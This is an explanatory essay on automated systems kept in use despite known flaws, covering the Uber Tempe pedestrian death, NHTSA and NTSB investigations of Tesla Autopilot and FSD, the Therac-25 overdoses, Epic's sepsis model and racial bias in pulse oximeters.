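Simple arithmetic explains part of the long quiet period before an accident. Take an invented fleet of robotaxis that sometimes fail to brake for people stepping out from between parked cars. Suppose that one encounter in 100,000 goes wrong and that the fleet has 2,000 such encounters a week, or 104,000 a year. Then

expected failures a year = 104,000 × 1/100,000 ≈ 1

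chance of at least one in a year = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^104,000 ≈ 65%.

The fleet therefore has a 35% chance of going a year without a failure, and about a 12% chance of going two. Its managers could easily take a failure-free year as evidence that the flaw is harmless, much as NASA did with its successful flights.

Now suppose the company makes its fleet ten times larger while its engineers halve the chance of failure. The cars have 1,040,000 encounters a year, and one in 200,000 goes wrong, so the company should expect about five failures a year. The engineers can truthfully report that the software is twice as safe per encounter, even though there are five times as many failures. To keep failures at one a year, they would have to cut the chance of failure tenfold.

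Most failures may still injure no one. If one in 20 hurts someone, the small fleet will injure a person about once every 19 years and the large one about once every four years. A flaw that seems harmless in a small fleet can therefore become plainly dangerous in a large one, even while the software improves.

### The same flaw in every car

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but cars with the same software can all fail in the same conditions. Suppose another invented fleet has 1,000 cars, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. On average, one car fails per day. If the failures are independent, ten or more cars will almost never fail on the same day. But suppose instead that the cars fail only in a certain kind of storm, which comes on one day in 1,000, and that every car fails when it comes. The average is still one failure per day, but the city's ambulances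 now have to deal with 1,000 stranded or crashed cars at once.

Real fleets fall somewhere in between, because the cars are in different places and approach a hazard from different angles. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove into Bay Area construction lanes, which looks more like the result of one shared weakness than seven separate mishaps. Human drivers also make mistakes at the same time, for instance on the first icy morning of winter, but when one driver misreads a road sign, every other driver doesn't automatically misread it too.

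Shared software also lets a company repair every car with one update, though a bad update can spread a new flaw just as widely. A second copy of the same model is of limited use as a backup, because it will probably misread the same scenes as the first.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car struck and killed her. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents and makes recommendations, but it is not a regulator. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes this sequence from the car's data:

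| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
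| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, when the car was traveling at 44 mph. The software needed her earlier positions to calculate where she was going. But according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded those positions and treated her as a new object. It then assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It could have used her observed movement to predict that she would cross, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

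With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. Three tenths of a second later that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second braking delay in emergencies because it worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. The car traveled about 60 feet in that second.

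By then, avoiding Herzberg would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. The design did not permit full braking merely to soften a collision, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car traveling at 39 mph, and braked only after the impact.

Volvo had equipped the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched this off whenever the test software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But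 Thatcham Research, a British test organization, recreated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

The operator was the remaining defense. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the driving time looking down toward it. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named her distraction as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver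 in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

### What Uber knew and what the investigation found

Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its operators routinely encountered people doing this, its training included dummies that jaywalked, and its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet its software did not include jaywalking among a pedestrian's possible goals.

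Uber also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them, even though supervisors rarely checked the videos from the cars. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. After a new tablet simplified the operators' work, Uber reduced the crew from two operators to one in the fall of 2017, which let it run more cars.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, also emailed a general warning to executives and lawyers. He wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He urged the unit to build a safety culture, Fortune (2018) reports. This account rests on press reports about an email obtained by The Information, a news site, and not on an NTSB finding. Miller's figure is hard to reconcile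 with Uber's records, which list 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months. He may have included minor damage or cars under manual control.

The investigation showed how these weaknesses combined. Each time the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and lost the record of her movement. The delay used up most of the remaining time, and the operator was watching her phone. The missing jaywalking function and the phone use were known flaws, but the tracking rule may not have been. Uber's engineers had written that rule, but it is less clear whether anyone had realized how it would affect the tracking of a person crossing the road.

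The Tempe crash supports the objection that holes in a system's defenses do not open at random, because Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic braking, removed the second operator and seldom checked on the remaining one. The crash also fits Leveson's account, because the software followed its design throughout. All the Volvo XC90s in Uber's test fleet, including 40 in Tempe, ran the same software, so any of them could have failed the same way.

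After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions and account for jaywalking. It removed the braking delay and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. Uber resumed testing nine months later, with two operators in each car and a speed limit of 25 mph. In Uber's simulation, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. These repairs were evidently possible, but Uber had not treated them as urgent before the crash in March 2018.

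### Hindsight and the ranking of warnings

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who were told its outcome judged it more likely than those who read the same facts without the outcome.

In 25 of the 37 incidents Uber had recorded before the Tempe crash, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. No test car had hit a pedestrian. The ten-year crash history of that stretch of road also listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries. A manager who ranked dangers by past incidents would have started with rear-end collisions.

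Ranking flaws by severity can fail to single out the one that leads to disaster. NASA put the O-rings in its most serious category more than three years before Challenger's last flight, but many other parts were in that category too. Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that many parts showed anomalies on every mission. Eroded O-rings therefore did not stand out as they do in hindsight.

Nobody knows what share of known flaws never cause harm, but a hypothetical example shows why it matters. Suppose a company has 1,000 open flaws, and five of them will cause a serious accident if nobody acts. A good reviewer flags four of those five, but also flags about 100 harmless ones, or 10%. Only about 4% of the flagged flaws are dangerous. After dozens of urgent warnings turn out to be false alarms, managers may stop listening to the reviewer, even though four of the warnings are correct.

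A company can rely less on such rankings by keeping defenses that work against many flaws. Uber, for example, could see the value of a second operator without predicting that its system would misclassify a pedestrian.

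## What has happened when cars with known flaws stayed on the road?

Uber paid test operators to watch the road, whereas Tesla relies on its customers to do so, in millions of cars and on almost any road. US investigators have been examining crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance since 2016, so it has the longest public record of any car system that stayed in use with known flaws.

Tesla has two such systems. *Autopilot* combines cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, or FSD, also makes turns and handles city streets. Drivers must watch the road when using either system. The software differs, so a finding about Autopilot may not hold for FSD.

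### Two crossing trucks

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was traveling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car hit the side of the trailer and passed under it, shearing off the car's roof and killing the driver. The truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds, but he neither braked nor steered.

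NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains why the car's automatic emergency braking did not respond either. The system braked only if the camera and the radar both detected an obstacle. The camera's software had learned to recognize vehicles from pictures of their rear ends, so it did not treat the side of a trailer as a target. The radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car.

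Engineers already knew about this weakness. An NHTSA-sponsored project had reported in 2011 that emergency braking could not respond reliably to crossing vehicles. After the crash, NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers, and none had designed its braking to respond reliably to crossing vehicles. The agency closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect, because the system had performed as designed and Tesla told drivers to pay full attention. It added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

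The NTSB judged the design more harshly. It named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation as the probable cause. It also listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the design let the car's driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed it on any road, and Tesla left the driver to decide where it was appropriate.

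The NTSB therefore asked Tesla and five other carmakers to make their software enforce such limits. It also asked them for a better way to measure drivers' attention than sensing a hand on the steering wheel. Tesla's cars sensed the small turning force of a hand on the wheel. If they detected none for a while, they displayed a warning, then sounded a chime, and finally slowed down. In September 2016, Tesla had begun disabling Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver kept ignoring the warnings.

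On March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a trailer that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the driver. By then Tesla had newer cameras, a newer computer and the stricter rule about ignored warnings, but the rule didn't help this driver, who had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before the crash. The software still allowed Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic. In its 2020 report on the crash, the NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use the system as a contributing factor. It also criticized NHTSA for having no way to check carmakers' safeguards.

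The Delray Beach crash is the clearer case of a known flaw, because by then Tesla had a specific warning from a fatal crash of the same kind. If Autopilot had been blocked on such roads, the driver would have had to steer the car himself, though nobody can say whether he would have seen the truck in time. In July 2023 a Model Y hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia, in a fatal crash that NHTSA included in its later review of Autopilot.

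### Parked emergency vehicles

In January 2018 a Model S on Autopilot ran into a fire truck parked along a freeway in Culver City, California. When NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, it knew of 11 crashes at emergency scenes, which had injured 17 people and killed one (Babst Calland, *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes Involving Autopilot*). Tesla sent its cars software meant to detect emergency lights better in the dark, and in October NHTSA asked for details of the change. By June 2022 the agency had found 16 such crashes, and its investigation covered 830,000 cars (Fortune, 2022).

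NHTSA then looked beyond crashes with emergency vehicles to whether Autopilot kept drivers attentive at all. Its staff reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside about half because the data were insufficient, the other driver was at fault, or the crash was otherwise irrelevant (NHTSA, *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). In 145 of the remaining 467 crashes, the car lost its grip on a slippery road, and in 111 the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident. In the other 211, which killed 14 people, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path.

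For 109 of the frontal crashes, the agency could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives these figures:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

Most of the drivers had time to act but did not use it. In 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of the drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet the drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks, so passing them did not mean a driver was ready to act.

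NHTSA also compared Autopilot with its competitors and called Tesla an outlier because it paired weak attention checks with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere. If a driver corrected the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off. Other systems paused and then resumed automatically, which made it easier for the driver to stay involved.

NHTSA's analysis supports the finding that the attention checks were inadequate, but it cannot show whether Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents. NHTSA studied crashes, and a driver who notices a fire truck and brakes in time does not appear in crash data.

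### The 2023 recall and the doubts about it

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every car with Autopilot it had sold in the US. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings, according to Electrek (2024). According to Tesla's description, quoted by Teslarati, a software update made visual alerts more prominent, made Autosteer simpler to turn on and off, and added checks on the driver, including when Autosteer was used away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed the checks would eventually lose access to Autosteer. The update partly met the NTSB's 2017 request, but Tesla's description does not include an outright block on using Autosteer on unsuitable roads.

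On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation and opened a recall query to investigate whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had also issued other updates that seemed to address the same problem, and NHTSA wanted to know why the recall did not include them.

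Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the remedy failed, since even a good one would not prevent every crash. To tell whether crashes had become rarer, NHTSA would need to know how many miles were driven on Autopilot before and after the update. The agency's own tests are more direct evidence. With the cabin camera covered, its testers found no difference between the original and updated software in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

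NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, by the end of 2025. Few recalls of mechanical parts reach that share, but the figure only measures how many cars received the remedy. The recall query still seems to be open, since a timeline that Digital Trends published in the fall of 2026 includes its opening but no result.

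### The Fairfield crash

Just before midnight on October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, where police were dealing with an earlier fatal crash. It passed cones, flares and emergency lights and struck a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged.

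When Digital Trends reported this, nobody had independently confirmed that FSD was on at the moment of impact. The California Highway Patrol had not released the car's model or software version. The car's data logs could show whether FSD was on, but until investigators publish them, the crash is not evidence of a software flaw.

A crash near Houston in June shows why this caution matters. A Model 3 drove into a house at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office he had been using Tesla's driving technology, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). The NTSB later found that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports.

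If the Fairfield driver's account is right, FSD failed to respond to a closed road, and the attention monitor either did not detect that he was asleep or did not wake him. Since 2024 Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. According to Tesla's owner's manual, this monitoring will not work in poor light, or if sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. If his account is wrong, the incident may be an ordinary case of a driver falling asleep.

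### Cars that did not notice they could not see

NHTSA's low-visibility investigation of FSD, EA26002, covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone, it added a *degradation detection system*. This software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and alert the driver early enough to take over. It is a *runtime monitor*, a component that watches a running system and intervenes when the system reaches set limits.

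NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine Tesla crashes. The one fatal crash, on November 28, 2023, killed a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the car's visibility monitor did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

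This kind of monitor has a simpler task than the driving software, because it only has to detect that the picture is washed out, not find the truck hidden in the glare. But a thin haze can hide a distant car while leaving the nearby lane markings clear, and the picture may then look good enough for the car to continue.

Tesla began work on an improved monitor on June 28, 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. The Associated Press (2026) reported that three crashes would not have happened with newer software, which goes further than NHTSA's wording because an earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it.

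NHTSA has not publicly explained why the update would have made no difference in the other six. The new monitor may still have missed the bad visibility, or detected it too late for the driver to react. At 60 mph a car covers 88 feet a second, so an alert two seconds before impact leaves 176 feet. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 132 feet before braking starts, and the remaining 44 feet are not nearly enough to stop.

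Making the monitor more sensitive can also cause more false alarms. If the cameras were dangerously impaired during one minute in 10,000, and the monitor caught nearly all of those minutes but gave a false alarm in one clear minute out of 1,000, the driver would get about ten false alarms for every real one and might learn to ignore them. NHTSA seems to be examining this trade-off. In July 2026 it asked Tesla for counts of missed and false detections, and for every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

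NHTSA's letter with these questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), also mentions that in 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. An alert without a chime annoys drivers less, but a driver who is looking away may not notice it. NHTSA asked what studies supported the change.

The letter also quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk and asks whether each is accurate. Musk had written that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and Tesla had written that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". These claims are hard to reconcile with a monitor meant to alert drivers when conditions are too poor for the cameras. A driver who believes the claims has less reason to watch the road in fog.

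Blocked cameras have also caused problems at parking speeds. Tesla's Summon feature drives a car through a parking lot while its owner stands outside. Electrek reports that in at least two cases, snow covered the cameras, the software did not detect the blockage, and the car hit parked vehicles. Tesla issued six software updates in 2025, the first of which improved detection of blocked cameras, and NHTSA closed its investigation of Summon.

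The low-visibility investigation is still open, as far as public documents show. It has reached the engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either seeks a recall or closes the case. The agency is also looking into six more incidents that may be related. It gave Tesla until August 12, 2026 to answer the July letter. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, such as running red lights.

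### Cameras alone, or radar and lidar too?

Most other developers of self-driving cars add radar, which sends out radio waves, or *lidar*, which measures distance with laser light. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons Musk gave for using only cameras. He said that people drive with their eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough, and that cameras had become so good that radar was adding more noise than useful information.

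Musk's comparison with people suggests that a camera-only car could in principle drive as well as a person. But people also crash in fog and glare, so the comparison is not a reason to reject a sensor that works in conditions where eyes do not.

His point about noise is stronger, because a car with two sensors needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. Suppose that a camera and a radar each miss 5% of real obstacles, each give a false alarm in one clear moment out of 1,000, and make their mistakes independently:

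| Rule for braking | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Only if both detect an obstacle | about 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| If either detects an obstacle | 0.25% | about 1 in 500 |

The Williston car followed the second rule, and its radar did not save the driver. The third rule catches far more obstacles but doubles the false alarms.

If fog makes the camera miss 90% of obstacles while the radar still misses 5%, a car that brakes when either sensor detects something will miss 4.5% of them, compared with 90% for a car with only a camera. The real numbers are unknown, but all nine crashes happened in conditions where a second kind of sensor would be most useful.

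Fog, glare and dust have little effect on radar, as Jalopnik argues, but its claim that the same is true of lidar is too generous, because fog scatters laser light. Radar gives a coarse picture, in which a stopped car can be hard to tell from a sign above the road. Adding sensors also doesn't correct bad decisions, as when Waymo's cars detected floodwater and drove into it.

Tesla has proposed a solution that keeps the cameras. According to NHTSA, Tesla claimed on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of vision in glare. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. This could recover detail that processing discards, but not light that fog or dust kept from reaching the sensor. In the July letter, NHTSA asked for test results and a list of which crashed cars had the feature.

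The agency also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks may show how Tesla understood the limits of cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) treats the request as a sign that NHTSA is now examining the decision to remove radar. That seems right, but the title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers concluded or whether managers overruled them.

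If NHTSA decided that radar was necessary, Tesla could perhaps switch it back on in older cars, but the many cars built since the change have no radar and would need new parts, as with Hardware 3. Where the cameras cannot see, a software update could at most give the driver a better warning.

### Tesla's 2026 software and its safety figures

On November 21, 2026, Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to a small group of owners, with a wide release planned for December. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reprints the release notes. Tesla claims that a new vision component, trained on millions of internet videos, improves the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25. The notes do not define a critical intervention or give the old rate, the new rate or the number of miles they are based on. No independent test supports the figure so far.

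If the claim is true, a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year and used to need one critical intervention every 1,000 miles would go from intervening once a month to about once every two years. The software would be much safer, but the driver would have to stay alert for about two years between interventions.

The release notes describe two changes to attention monitoring, one that extends it and one that loosens it. Tesla says the cabin camera can now monitor more drivers who wear hats or sunglasses, which would reduce a limitation that its manual admits. It also says it is "decreasing strictness in higher speed driver profiles", apparently the settings in which the car drives faster, but gives no safety reason for this. A year earlier, when a user asked whether he could text while using FSD, Musk answered that it depended on the surrounding traffic.

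Tesla generally replies to critics that its systems make driving safer. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported roughly one crash per 6.4 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per million miles without it. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in a June letter to NHTSA, which called the analysis behind Tesla's claims for FSD "weak and misleading".

Tesla's published crash rates are difficult to compare with others because they count different events. According to NHTSA, Tesla generally counts crashes in which an airbag or a similar device went off, and only 18% of police-reported crashes set off an airbag. A fleet with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles could therefore report one every 2.8 million miles if it counted only crashes that set off an airbag.

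Comparing Teslas with other Teslas avoids this difficulty, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer anyway. A fair comparison would match road type, weather, car age and kind of driver. It would also have to separate the software's performance from the driver's, because a driver who grabs the wheel in time prevents a crash that would have counted against the software.

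Tesla does not learn of every crash, either. A car reports its own crash only if it has a cellular connection and its antenna survives, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned about this way. In the low-visibility investigation, Tesla described gaps in its data and labeling that kept it from identifying crashes consistently. Outsiders know even less. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly US crashes from federal filings, but the public versions of those filings are redacted.

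## What has happened when medical AI with known flaws stayed in use?

Unlike a car crash, a medical system's failure often goes unrecognized, because the patients were already ill and an injury can look like part of the disease. In the 1980s, doctors mistook injuries for disease in patients treated with the Therac-25, a radiation machine controlled by conventional software rather than AI.

### The Therac-25

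Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray mode needs an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron mode does, and a turntable moves metal parts into the beam to convert it to X-rays and spread it. If the strong beam comes on while the turntable is in the wrong position, the patient receives an enormous overdose. The older Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL left some of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, and its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors.

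Hospitals in the US and Canada installed 11 of the machines. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstruct six massive overdoses:

| Overdose | AECL's response |
|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | Told the hospital's physicist that the malfunction he suspected was impossible |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | Blamed a switch and modified it |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Denied that the machine or its operator could have caused the injury |
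| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | Denied that an overdose was possible and suggested an electrical fault |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Confirmed a software fault after the hospital's physicist had reproduced it |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | Found a second software fault |

The patient in Marietta told the technician that the machine had burned her. Her oncologist at first attributed the reddened skin to her disease or a normal reaction, and the hospital kept treating her on the same machine.

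AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton malfunction and admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could only suspect the cause. Yet it told hospitals that the modified switch system was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude" (100,000 times). When a patient in Yakima then developed a striped burn, the staff considered whether her heating pad had caused it. Their physicist later wrote that AECL's claimed improvement was why they had not suspected the overdose.

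In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stop completely after a dose malfunction. At the time, operators could press a key to continue, up to five times. AECL only reduced the limit to three. In Tyler, Texas, the following March, the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and the operator pressed the key. The beam struck the patient a second time as he was getting up to find help. He should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. The hospital found no electrical fault and put the machine back into service on April 7. Four days later, the machine overdosed another man, who died within three weeks.

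Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will. If she corrected the treatment mode within about eight seconds, the screen showed the new mode but the software kept some of the settings for the old one. As an interim fix, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape the switch underneath so that nobody could use it. The FDA objected that AECL's letter described neither the defect nor the danger.

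The second, unrelated fault was in a counter that the software used to decide whether to check the turntable. Zero meant that no check was needed, but the counter could only go up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. In January 1987 an operator in Yakima gave a command just as this happened. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died in April of complications related to the overdose. An AECL manager said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented this one, but nine months after Tyler, AECL had not yet installed them.

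The Therac-20 had the same editing fault that caused the Tyler overdoses, but at the University of Chicago the fault only blew fuses, because independent circuits kept the beam off. This is unusually good evidence for independent protection, since the same fault existed in machines with and without such circuits. In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the Therac-25, and AECL then added independent hardware protection.

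Leveson and Turner add that coding errors like these cause few computer-related accidents. More often, the program does what its specification requires, but the specification is wrong or incomplete. Epic's sepsis model had problems of this second kind.

### Epic's sepsis model

*Sepsis* is a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released a model that uses those records to calculate each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

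In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared its scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalizations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's *AUC*, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63. A coin toss would get 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

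At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis. In most of the flagged sepsis cases, doctors had already given antibiotics in time, so the alert gave them little new information.

Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup, with a low threshold and without the tuning a hospital would normally do. A higher threshold would have caused fewer false alarms but missed more sepsis, and it would not have changed the AUC, which covers all thresholds. The first version's coefficients were fixed, so hospitals could not retrain it on their own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other independent tests found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The best of these matches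 Epic's figures, so the model worked in some places, but a hospital could only find out whether it worked there by testing it.

One suspected weakness was that the first version used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on these orders can score well in a test but alert doctors only to what they already know.

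In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different kind of model, a large set of decision trees, and can learn from each hospital's own records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that Epic also trained it on the current clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems that had switched to it. The table shows its performance at thresholds that catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

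| Health system | AUC | Flagged encounters with sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But most alerts are still false, and although hospitals can reduce their number by silencing repeats, this doesn't make them more accurate. The score threshold that detected 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

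The 60% also leaves out the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that had begun before the model could give a usable score. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because these scores are unreliable. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it warns of only about 42% of all cases in time.

All four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients, and the study did not measure whether it saved lives. Still, many customers did not use the much better version that Epic had available. By Epic's count, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations were still using the original. Wong and colleagues do not explain the delay. Training and testing the model on local records takes staff and money, which some hospitals may not have.

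### Pulse oximeters and the algorithms that use them

A *pulse oximeter* is a finger clip that estimates how much oxygen a patient's blood is carrying. It shines red and infrared light through the skin and compares how much of each the blood absorbs. Skin pigment affects the measurement, and the device tends to read too high on darker skin. The oximeter need not contain any AI, but a model that uses its readings inherits the error.

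Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago, according to a *JAMA* article summarized in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. It attracted wide attention only in December 2020, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* comparing oximeter readings with direct measurements of oxygen in arterial blood. According to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for medical instructors, when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients.

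Newer devices have the same problem. A study of more than 900 intensive care patients in England tested five oximeters that the National Health Service had issued for home use during the pandemic. HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026) reports that all five read higher on darker skin, by up to 1.5 percentage points on average. If an algorithm sends an alert at 92% or below, a patient whose true level is 91% may get a reading of 92.5%, and no alert is sent.

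Having the software subtract the average error would not solve the problem, because the errors also vary more from one reading to the next in Black patients. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* describes a study of about 151,000 patients in which the readings were on average 0.6 points too high for Black patients and 0.2 points too low for white patients. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the errors vary, was 9.1 points for Black patients and 6.3 for white patients. If the software subtracted 0.6 from every reading, one that was eight points too high would still be 7.4 points too high. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* also found a greater average error and less consistent readings in Black patients in US veterans' hospitals.

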